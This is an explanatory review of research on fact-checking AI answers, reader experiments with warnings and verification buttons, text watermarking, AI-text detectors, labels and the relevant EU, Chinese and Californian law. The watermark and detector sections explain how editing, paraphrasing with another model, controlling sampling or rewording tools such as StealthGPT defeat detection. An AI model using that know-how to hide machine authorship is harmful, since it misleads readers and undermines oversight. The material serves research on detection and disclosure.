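Thorough checking is slow. The method that Rajendhran and colleagues started from takes about 100 seconds to check an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. It needs 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more calls to reach verdicts. Splitting claims more finely adds to the delay because every part needs its own search and verdict (*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, 2026).

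Rajendhran and colleagues cut the time to about 15 seconds by training a single model to extract and judge all the claims at once. But the model matched both the claims and the verdicts of the slower method only 66% of the time, reached a different verdict on 18% of claims, and missed another 15%. Checking against a long document takes time even without a search. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports 34 to 38 seconds per check for its own models and about 50 seconds for leading commercial ones.

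Checking also costs more than writing. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI agent's check of a false article cost 3 to 169 times as much as producing the article. Human checking costs even more. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per short biography in 2023. A company could save money by checking only the claims that would do the most harm if they were wrong, or by trying cheaper models first, as GauntletScore does. When its two cheaper models confidently agreed that a source supported a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this happened for only 20% of claims, and a more expensive model had to help with the rest.

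## Experiments on giving readers fact checks

Readers can still make mistakes when they have an accurate fact-checker. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a medical trial by Bean and colleagues in which language models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their ordinary resources.

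A reader benefits from a fact check only if they suspect that a statement may be wrong, verify it and then act on the result. Blanchard and colleagues point out that most experiments measure only whether people end up relying on the statement. These experiments can show that a safeguard failed, but not at which step.

### Warnings and verification buttons

Many chatbots display a short notice that they can make mistakes. The notice takes developers almost no effort to add, but it leaves all the checking to the reader. Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, compared such a warning with more demanding alternatives. They told 477 participants that the study was a test of a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent the assistant one question from a prepared list, received false information and rated how credible that information was.

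Participants used either a highly conversational chatbot or a less conversational one, and each saw one of four versions of the page. One version had no verification option, and another had a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. The other two had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Participants had to click the button to continue in one of these versions and could ignore it in the other.

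Participants found the more conversational chatbot more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that an icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so.

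The effect of conversational style is better established than the reason for it. The journal article reports that a conversational style made people less likely to see the chatbot as mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. An earlier conference abstract by Liao and Sundar on the same experiment instead attributed the effect to stronger social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone.

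People who chose to click may already have doubted the answer, so comparing them with people who didn't click could exaggerate the effect of the check. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click. For the optional button, a fair comparison includes everyone who had the option. If checking lowers credibility by one point and half the group checks, the group's average falls by only half a point.

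Every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of credibility counted as an improvement. A button that made people doubt everything would have looked as good as one that picked out errors. The experiment therefore shows that checking can reduce belief in falsehoods, but not that it helps people tell true answers from false ones.

Other studies also found that general warnings do little. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to diagnose three ambiguous cases, then showed them a contrary diagnosis attributed to ChatGPT. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without a warning and 15.9% of the time with one. Because they mostly ignored the advice even without a warning, a warning could not have reduced their reliance on it by much. Three experiments in *Always Check Important Information!* found that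 the type of disclaimer did not affect how people perceived AI-written scientific text.

Warnings can also make people more suspicious without improving their judgment. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a message discrediting AI as a source lowered general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation. In another experiment, by Bo and colleagues, a disclaimer and two other measures reduced the 400 participants' reliance on wrong advice in some conditions, but generally didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

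More specific warnings look more promising. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, also in the review, people spotted more errors when they were told where an AI system tended to fail. For example, readers warned that a chatbot often invents page numbers would know to check them.

### Who chooses to check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country ranks second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were correct. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a web search button or use any other site, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

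Most participants checked either everything or nothing, with 82 visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never visiting them. Checking depended heavily on the person and hardly at all on the question. Participants checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. A plausible wrong answer gives readers no particular reason to check it, so they can't be expected to focus their checking on the answers that need it.

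Checking other sources also had limited benefits. Participants who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. Those who consulted other AI sources were more accurate, but the benefit was clear only when the original chatbot had been right. The second source may therefore have done more to reassure people about correct answers than to help them reject wrong ones, which would make sense if different models make the same mistakes.

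Web search would probably help more with ordinary questions. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a participant who searched could easily find the same error.

The researchers also tested a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" It roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer. This fits Liao and Sundar's finding about conversational style. But the warm version did not clearly lower accuracy, perhaps because many people who rejected its wrong answer chose another wrong one.

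People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. They did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so participants' experience with the chatbot may have influenced it.

Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, asked 1,417 people in Germany which AI answers about the 2024 European elections they would verify. Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made participants more likely to say they would verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. They were more likely to say they would verify answers they already doubted.

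Sources can still help people reach the right answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions to answer, along with prepared responses from an imaginary model called Theta. Clickable sources made participants rely more on Theta's right answers and less on its wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on both, as they did in Palod and colleagues' study of exam answers.

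These findings about sources are compatible, because a link makes checking easier for readers who want to check, while a respected name may reassure the rest. The danger is greatest when the cited page doesn't support the claim, because only readers who open the link can find out.

### When the checker is unsure or wrong

A platform could save readers the effort of checking by showing a verdict under every item. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 2,159 Americans and 40 real political headlines. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Each participant saw the headlines either alone, with fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5, with the option to click to see those checks, or with fact checks written by people.

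ChatGPT caught 90% of the false headlines, but this figure is a poor guide to its quality. A program that called every headline false would have caught 100%. ChatGPT did much worse on true headlines:

| | Marked true | Unsure | Marked false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

A reanalysis in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) puts ChatGPT's overall accuracy at 52%, counting "unsure" as wrong.

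ChatGPT's fact checks did not improve discernment. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among participants who automatically saw the checks than among those who saw none, but this difference could be due to chance. Human fact checks raised discernment by 18 points, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines.

Some of ChatGPT's checks made readers' beliefs less accurate. Belief fell by about 13 points for the four true headlines it marked false, and rose by about 9 points for the two false headlines it was unsure about. Averaged over all the headlines, these changes lower discernment by about 3.5 points, most of the 4.5-point difference.

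The experiment does not prove that people write better fact checks than machines can. The human checks always included a correct, clearly stated verdict and information on whether the publisher was reliable. A machine's checks might have worked as well if they had been equally accurate and clear. DeVerna and colleagues also collected the results for the human checks in 2024, a year after the others, so they did not randomly assign participants between the human checks and the other conditions.

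ChatGPT's unsure responses often stated that an event was possible but that ChatGPT had no information on whether it had happened. Readers may have taken "possible" as mild support. Abstention prevents hallucinations but can still mislead readers. A plainer statement, such as "I found no evidence either way", might work better. The result comes from only two headlines.

Self-selection was also a problem in this experiment. Participants who could choose opened about 22 of the 40 checks on average, but about half opened nearly all of the checks and the rest opened only a few. People who opened a check that correctly marked a headline false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who left the check closed.

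The checks probably did not cause this rise, because participants who saw them automatically did not show it. People may have opened checks on headlines they already believed, hoping for confirmation. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, by contrast, people who clicked believed less. Self-selection can therefore make a check look either better or worse than it is.

### Checks by a newer model

ChatGPT 3.5 could not search the web, which may explain why it was unsure about so many true headlines, most of which were more recent than the false ones. In a newer experiment, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans discussed recent political headlines with chatbots based on GPT-5.1. These chatbots could search the web and had instructions to consult fact-checking sites where possible. Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point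 scale before and after the conversation.

The chatbots gave the right verdict on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the version and whether the headline was true. Participants in one study used a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, while those in the other chose between them.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, assigned chatbots | Change in trust, chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True, marked true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
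| True, marked false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, marked unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, marked false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, marked true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, marked unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

People generally followed the verdict, right or wrong, and the chatbot's politics made little difference. The value of such a checker therefore depends mainly on its accuracy. Suppose that it is right about a share *p* of both true and false headlines and never answers "unverifiable". Using the figures for assigned chatbots, the gap in trust between true and false headlines changes by

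[0.93*p* − 0.96(1 − *p*)] + [0.78*p* − 0.45(1 − *p*)] = 3.12*p* − 1.41

A checker that guessed at random would widen the gap by only 0.15 points, while one that was right 90% of the time would widen it by 1.4. A checker that was right less than about 45% of the time would make people worse at telling true from false. This assumes people would keep following a checker that was often wrong, which is plausible only if they didn't discover its mistakes.

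The experiment had no group that rated headlines twice without seeing a fact check, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the headlines a second time. But this would not easily explain why trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell after the opposite one.

The results are much better than those for ChatGPT 3.5, but the experiment also used new headlines, measured trust instead of belief and let people question the checker. He and colleagues suggest that the live conversations, more recent headlines and web search could all have contributed. The newer checker's higher accuracy probably explains much of the improvement, since people followed wrong verdicts in both experiments.

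A verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both studies, whereas ChatGPT's unsure responses did not. But the verdict also lowered trust in true headlines in one of the studies, so readers sometimes took "unverifiable" to mean false.

### After a month of help

Fact checks might also teach people to recognize falsehoods on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and judged new items alone.

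Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the chatbot's help. When participants started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations. But their unaided accuracy on new items after the conversations was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the drop was on fake items, which participants increasingly accepted as real.

Rani and colleagues warn that AI help may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term. Their results only partly support this. Lasting damage should also reduce accuracy at the start of each session, before participants receive any help. Accuracy at that stage fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the fall could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7).

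Tiredness or temporary dependence on the chatbot could explain the larger fall after the conversations. The study also had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so it cannot rule out that participants lost interest over the month. The evidence that they learned little is stronger, although a loss of interest could have hidden some learning.

Some participants thought they had learned more than they had. Over the month, 18 of the 67 went from skepticism about the chatbot to confidence in it. One of these 18 complained in week 0 that the chatbot had taught them nothing and cited no sources, but said in week 4 that it had taught them to compare several sources.

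The 21-point gain is a best case, because the researchers tested the system on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong. Participants who followed the system were therefore almost always right, and they had almost no chance to practice noticing the mistakes that real checkers make.

Chatbots might teach people more by asking questions than by giving answers. Participants were somewhat more accurate on new fake items after conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29). But the researchers classified 21 conversational strategies, and with that many, a correlation this weak could easily arise by chance.

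### Automatic or optional checks

Fact checks help fewer people when they take more effort to use. Suppose that half of readers open an optional check, that it is right 90% of the time, and that 80% of readers who believed a falsehood accept the correction. The check corrects 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 36%, of the readers who believed the falsehood. Showing the verdict to every reader automatically would correct 72%. These rates are similar to some in the experiments, but the experimental rates come from different tasks, so the result is only an illustration.

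Automatic checks also spread their mistakes more widely. When false headlines are rare, even a fairly accurate checker can reject more true ones than false ones. In He and colleagues' experiment, a wrong verdict lowered trust in a true headline more than it raised trust in a false one.

Making the check optional does not solve this problem if people open it equally often for true and false items. If half as many people read the check, it would correct half as many errors and do half as much damage. Participants in DeVerna and colleagues' study opened checks about as often on true headlines as on false ones, and those in Yazan and colleagues' study did not check wrong answers more often than right ones. In Knor and colleagues' experiment, an answer's accuracy did affect whether people verified it, so on some subjects readers may be better at choosing what to check.

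A platform could instead show verdicts only when the evidence is strong. This would reduce wrong verdicts, but readers might assume that unmarked items had passed a check. In an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues (cited by He and colleagues), putting warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate. Labeling unmarked items "not checked" might prevent this.

The best time to show a check is less clear, because none of these experiments compared the same check at different times. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's checks appeared with the headlines. Participants who talked to the newer chatbots had already given an opinion and often changed it, so a late correction can work. But these participants had to stay and discuss the item, while an ordinary reader may have left the page. With breaking news, an early verdict would reach more readers but would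 rest on less evidence.

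## Marking machine-written text and the duties of those who publish it

Watermarks, provenance records, detection software and labels are meant to show where a text came from, not whether it is true. Suppose 20% of machine-written articles and 10% of human-written ones contain a serious error. A reader who identified and rejected every machine-written article would discard four sound articles for each faulty one, and would still believe the errors in the human-written articles.

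Whether a person or a machine wrote a text matters more when the text makes claims about its author. A restaurant review that says "I ate here on Friday" is false if nobody did, so proof that a machine invented the review also proves that it is false. Few news articles or emails depend on their author in this way for their truth.

Rules about publication make a person or company answerable for a text, whoever or whatever wrote it, and so give them a reason to check it.

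### How a text watermark works

A language model normally uses a random number to choose each word from the likely options. A watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the previous few words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random, but anyone who knows which digits the players used can check the game against them.

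The best-known method is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Anthropic has adapted for its Claude models. It chooses each word through a small tournament. *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with a sentence that begins "The weather today is cold and". The model supplies four possible next words with their probabilities, and the key assigns each word a 1 or a 0 for each of three rounds.

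| Word | Probability | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gloomy | 15% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cloudy | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The program draws eight words according to their probabilities, so "grey" usually appears several times, and then pairs them off. In each pair, the word with the higher number for that round advances, and the program breaks ties at random. In Raschka's example, "grey" beats "overcast" in the final round.

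The tournament favors words with 1s. Here those are "grey" and "cloudy", which have a combined probability of 55%. The winner of a first-round pair has a 1 unless both entrants have a 0, so the chance of a 1 rises to 1 − 0.45², or about 80%. The next time the model describes the weather, the preceding words will probably be different, so the key will produce different numbers. "Grey" therefore gains no lasting advantage, and readers see no pattern.

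To detect the watermark, software with the key recalculates the numbers for every word in a text and counts the 1s. Ordinary text should have about half. If a text has *n* numbers and a share *s* of them are 1s, then

*z* = 2√*n* × (*s* − 0.5)

where *z* measures how far the count lies above chance, in standard deviations. Suppose that watermarked text averages 60% 1s. With 50 numbers, *z* is 1.4, a score that about 8% of unmarked texts would reach by luck. With 400 numbers, *z* is 4, which only about one unmarked text in 30,000 would reach. The formula treats the numbers as independent, which is a simplification, but it shows why a watermark works well on an essay and badly on a one-line review. It also shows that whoever runs the detector can decide in advance how many false alarms to accept.

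Google DeepMind tested whether its watermark affected writing quality, using about 20 million live responses from its Gemini models. According to Nature Asia, the results suggested no loss of quality in the mode designed to preserve it, while another mode gives up a little quality for a stronger watermark. Anthropic adds that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. This is good evidence that readers don't notice the watermark. The results don't show how often a detector finds the watermark after someone edits the text, and Anthropic's explanation gives no error rates for its own detector.

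### Short texts, edits and other models

A watermark works only where several words could plausibly come next. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right continuation is "Mathematica", so almost every candidate the model draws is the same word and the watermark's key has almost no effect. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker watermark than casual prose. A hallucination might carry a stronger one, because a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday may give similar probabilities to many dates, and the key then helps decide which wrong date appears. But a detector scores whole passages, so it couldn't use this to pick out the false date.

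Editing weakens a watermark's signal. In Raschka's example, a seven-word sentence has 16 ones out of a possible 21, above his threshold of 14. Changing "today" to "now" and "grey" to "overcast" lowers the count to 12, and the detector no longer reports a watermark.

Real edits can do more damage than the one in the example, which leaves the other five words' scores unchanged. The numbers for each word depend on the words before it, so if the key uses the previous four words, changing one word also scrambles the scores of the next four. Someone who changed every fifth word would leave almost nothing to detect. Edits confined to one paragraph would leave the rest intact, which may be why Anthropic expects a watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. If some of the signal survives, a longer text can make up for the loss. For example, if edits reduce the share of 1s from 60%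 to 55%, a detector needs four times as much text to reach the same confidence.

Few people would rewrite a long text by hand, but another model can do it in seconds. Raschka describes a user passing Claude's text to a model on their own computer, and suggests that the result may just be worse machine-written text. People who run their own model also control how it picks words, so they can leave the watermark out.

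Companies that watermark text can't recognise one another's watermarks, because each has its own key. Anthropic's detector can estimate whether Claude helped to write a text, but it can't confirm that a person or another company's model wrote it. Coverage is also uneven. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's marking efforts centred on images and audio. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks, although the watermark may fail on six older ones if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

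Most readers can't check text for a watermark. Anthropic currently offers its detector only to selected organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers. Opening it to everyone would let readers check suspicious text, but it would also let deceivers edit their text until the detector no longer found a watermark. According to Compliance Hub, a European code of practice requires the companies that signed it to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027.

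A detected watermark is easy to misread. When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a watermark even if a person wrote the original and every statement in it is true. A politician who wanted to disown a genuine leaked letter could point to the watermark in a newspaper's translation, which would be a new form of the liar's dividend. Proofreading is less of a problem because correcting a few commas usually leaves too little of a watermark to detect.

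### Why copied text loses its provenance record

The main standard for provenance records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A program that makes or edits a file attaches a note recording what it did, signed with a private cryptographic key. Other software can verify who signed the note and whether anyone has altered it or the file since. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use the standard, and Claude attaches such records to supported files, including PNG and JPEG images.

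Forging a signature is very hard, but the whole record is easy to remove, even by accident, when someone re-saves a file, converts it to another format or takes a screenshot. Plain text has a more basic problem because the record is attached to the file, not the words. Copying a paragraph from a signed document into an email transfers only the characters, and a customer review box accepts only characters. A watermark survives copying because it is in the choice of words.

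Provenance records suit complete documents at their original source. A newspaper could sign its articles, and a reader who doubted that an article was genuine could check the signature. A missing record would mean little, since most honest text has never had one. A valid record would prove only that the newspaper published the article, which could still be wrong.

### Software that judges by style

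Detection software looks for patterns typical of machine writing, so it doesn't need a key or the cooperation of the company that made the model. GPTZero, for example, measures how surprising the word choices are and how much that surprise varies through the text. Pangram and Originality.ai are trained on large numbers of human and machine texts.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested these three detectors and an older free one on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and a matching set from each of four language models. The human passages included news articles, résumés, reviews and extracts from novels. The research group Epoch AI ran a harder test on the versions of the detectors available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, then gave three newer models five passages by each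 author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The models also wrote on the same topics from a plain prompt of a few words.

| Detector | Human texts flagged, 2025 | Machine texts missed, 2025 | Human texts flagged, 2026 | Missed, plain prompt, 2026 | Missed, imitated style, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1–3% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |

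*The 2025 figures use a cut-off of 0.5 on each detector's scale from 0 to 1, and ranges cover the four models.*

Commercial detectors are far better at identifying plain machine text than ordinary readers, whose accuracy is often close to chance. But the free detector, RoBERTa, flagged 95% of the human passages as machine-written at the same cut-off, so a tool isn't necessarily accurate because a website calls it a detector.

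Jabarian and Imas also report results with cut-offs tuned to each detector and type of text. With these cut-offs, Originality.ai missed at most about 4% of Claude Opus 4's passages in any genre, compared with 37% of the model's passages overall at the fixed cut-off. But they tuned the cut-offs on the same passages they then scored. This overstates every detector's accuracy, because a school or website would not know in advance which passages were machine-written.

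When language models imitated an author's style, the detectors missed between one in ten and nearly one in five of the texts. They did worst on scientific writing, missing 24% to 29%. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro. These misses include verdicts of "mixed", which Epoch AI counted as failures. Counting them as successes would lower Pangram's overall miss rate for imitated texts from 10% to 6%.

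Rewording tools are another way to evade detection. When Jabarian and Imas ran the machine texts through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites them to seem human, GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones. Short texts also caused problems. GPTZero missed 20% of the restaurant reviews under 50 words written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Pangram missed 7%. Pangram also wrongly flagged 2.5% of the human-written reviews of that length. Some of the figures for short texts are based on very few passages; GPTZero's worst result, missing 44% of short news items by Claude Opus 4, appears to be four out of nine.

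### Who pays for false alarms

A false alarm always falls on someone who wrote their own work, whereas a missed machine text may do no harm if what it says is true. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms concerned fiction, where it flagged 10% of the human passages. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 stories, of which 100 are machine-written from plain prompts. At these rates the software would flag 99 of the machine-written stories and about 87 of the human-written ones, so nearly half of its accusations would be false. Results vary between tests, however. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that in a trial by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, Originality.ai and Pangram reliably recognised human writing, while some other detectors failed on every text.

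Pangram and GPTZero did not flag any human-written passages as machine-written in Epoch AI's test, but they might still do so elsewhere. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human-written passages would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 495 independent passages. At that rate, a university that checked 20,000 honest essays would falsely accuse about 120 students. The test's passages weren't fully independent, because each author supplied five. Neither study looked separately at students or people writing in a second language, who have good reason to worry about detectors.

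Jabarian and Imas recommend choosing the highest tolerable rate of false accusations first, then adjusting the detector to meet it and accepting however many machine texts it misses. This rightly leaves the decision to the people who will act on the result. But one of the limits they tried was one false accusation in 10,000, and their 1,992 human passages are too few to verify that the detector meets it.

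Detectors also can't show how a writer used AI. Jabarian and Imas mention a second-language writer who has a model rephrase a draft, and someone who only uses software to correct the grammar. A teacher might object to only one of these uses, and a reader who cares about accuracy might object to neither. Axios reports that the newsletter platform Substack has built Pangram's software into its site, so readers there may soon be making these judgments themselves.

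### Labels that readers overlook

A visible label avoids the technical problems if the publisher is honest and readers notice the label. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) asked 774 German adults to read a short text by ChatGPT about diets, supplements or snacks. Half of the participants saw a sentence directly below the text stating that ChatGPT had written it.

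Only 41.5% of those who saw the labelled version later recalled any mention of who wrote it. Even this may overstate how many noticed the label, since 6.9% of the people whose text had no label also said that it named a source. If those who missed the label made the same mistake at the same rate, only about 37% noticed it. Those who did tended to be better educated and to know more about nutrition, so the people who might have needed the label most were the least likely to notice it.

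Participants found the labelled and unlabelled texts about equally trustworthy, and were about equally willing to follow or share the advice. This fits Li and Yang's finding that labels barely changed how credible people found health news. A nutrition scientist had checked that the texts were correct, so there was no false advice to protect readers from, and a label that lowered trust would have done harm.

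The test measured memory as well as attention. Participants rated the text and drafted a message about it to a friend before answering the question about its source, so some may have noticed the label and forgotten it. Readers might also notice a label more often above the text than below it. But people scrolling through a news feed probably read less carefully than participants who have agreed to answer questions, so they may miss labels more often.

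### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules for text, in Article 50 of its AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain two duties under these rules. Companies that provide AI systems must give generated text a mark that software can read. Organisations that use AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose this to readers. Readers can't see the mark, so only the disclosure informs them directly.

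The duty to disclose has a large exception for text that a person has reviewed or an editor has controlled, provided someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the review must be substantive, and that the exception no longer applies if AI significantly changes the text after approval. The exception is sensible if the aim is accuracy, since a careful editor can remove an error that a label would leave in place. But readers can't tell from an unlabelled article whether a person wrote it, an editor reviewed a machine's draft or the publisher ignored the law. Since disclosing AI use tends to reduce trust, publishers also have a motive to overstate how much they review.

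Much everyday communication falls outside the duty to disclose, which doesn't apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as writing a private email or reviewing a hotel as a customer. Social media companies that only carry other people's text have no duty under Article 50 either, although the Commission encourages them to preserve marks. The marking duty also exempts standard editing that doesn't substantially change what the user wrote.

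Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted in July gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. The extension did not cover the article's other duties, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for failing to mark output at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

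Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. By 18 November the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and news sites such as Lithuania's Delfi and 15min. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models anyone can download, are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and prove compliance in some other way.

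China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, make platforms as well as providers responsible for labelling. Providers of chatbots and writing tools must attach a visible notice to generated text and put a hidden record in the metadata of files. Platforms must check for these marks and label posts as generated, possibly generated or suspected of being generated, depending on the evidence. People who post generated content must declare it. A provider may leave off the visible notice at a user's request, but only if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps a record for at least six months.

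California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to mark generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. The act does not cover text. Amendments passed in 2025 delayed its start from January to August 2026.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine-readable mark on text** | Required | Required in file metadata | Not required |
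| **Visible label on text** | Public-interest text without human review and editorial responsibility | Text from chatbots and writing tools | Not required |
| **Duty on platforms** | None under Article 50 | Look for marks and label posts | From 2027, show provenance data for images, video and audio |

It is too early to judge the European rules, since the marking duty has covered older systems for only a few days. A count of signatures or watermarked models would show whether companies comply, but not whether readers believe fewer falsehoods. Researchers could test that by comparing what people believe before and after labels appear, using both true and false texts.

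### Editors and lawyers who answer for the text

Many newsrooms set rules on AI before lawmakers did. In 2023 the Associated Press told its journalists to treat anything a generative AI tool produced as unvetted source material and to check it like any other tip. Such a rule works only if someone does the checking. The technology site CNET published 77 articles written with an AI tool and assured readers that editors had reviewed them. After outsiders found mistakes, CNET checked the articles again and corrected 41. Many of the corrections were minor, but they show that the first review missed problems in more than half of the articles. They don't show that the tool made more errors than CNET's staff, because CNET did not recheck a similar set of human-written articles.

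In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which most of the books did not exist. A freelancer had used AI to compile the list for a company that supplied the paper with a ready-made supplement. The paper's name made the list look trustworthy, and readers might have assumed that someone at the newspaper had checked it, but nobody had.

Courts rely mainly on Rule 11 of the American federal rules for civil cases, which is much older than language models. It requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law before signing a filing, and makes them responsible for what they sign. The New York judge who sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 over cases invented by ChatGPT wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not improper in itself, but that lawyers had to make sure their filings were accurate. Some judges have added their own rules. In 2023, Brantley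 Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI for drafting or that a person had checked its output against traditional legal sources. The federal appeals court that covers Texas considered a similar requirement for its own cases but decided in 2024 not to adopt it.

Lawyers have continued to file invented cases despite their duty to check, as Charlotin's collection of rulings shows. Nobody has measured how much the fear of sanctions deters them, or compared courts that require a certificate with similar courts that don't.

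Holding people responsible for false text probably works better in court than in most publishing, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for mistakes. A lawyer can gain an advantage by finding that a case cited by the other side doesn't exist, and the judge can then punish whoever signed the filing. Newspaper readers have no opposing lawyer to check articles for them, and an anonymous website may have no editor to hold responsible.
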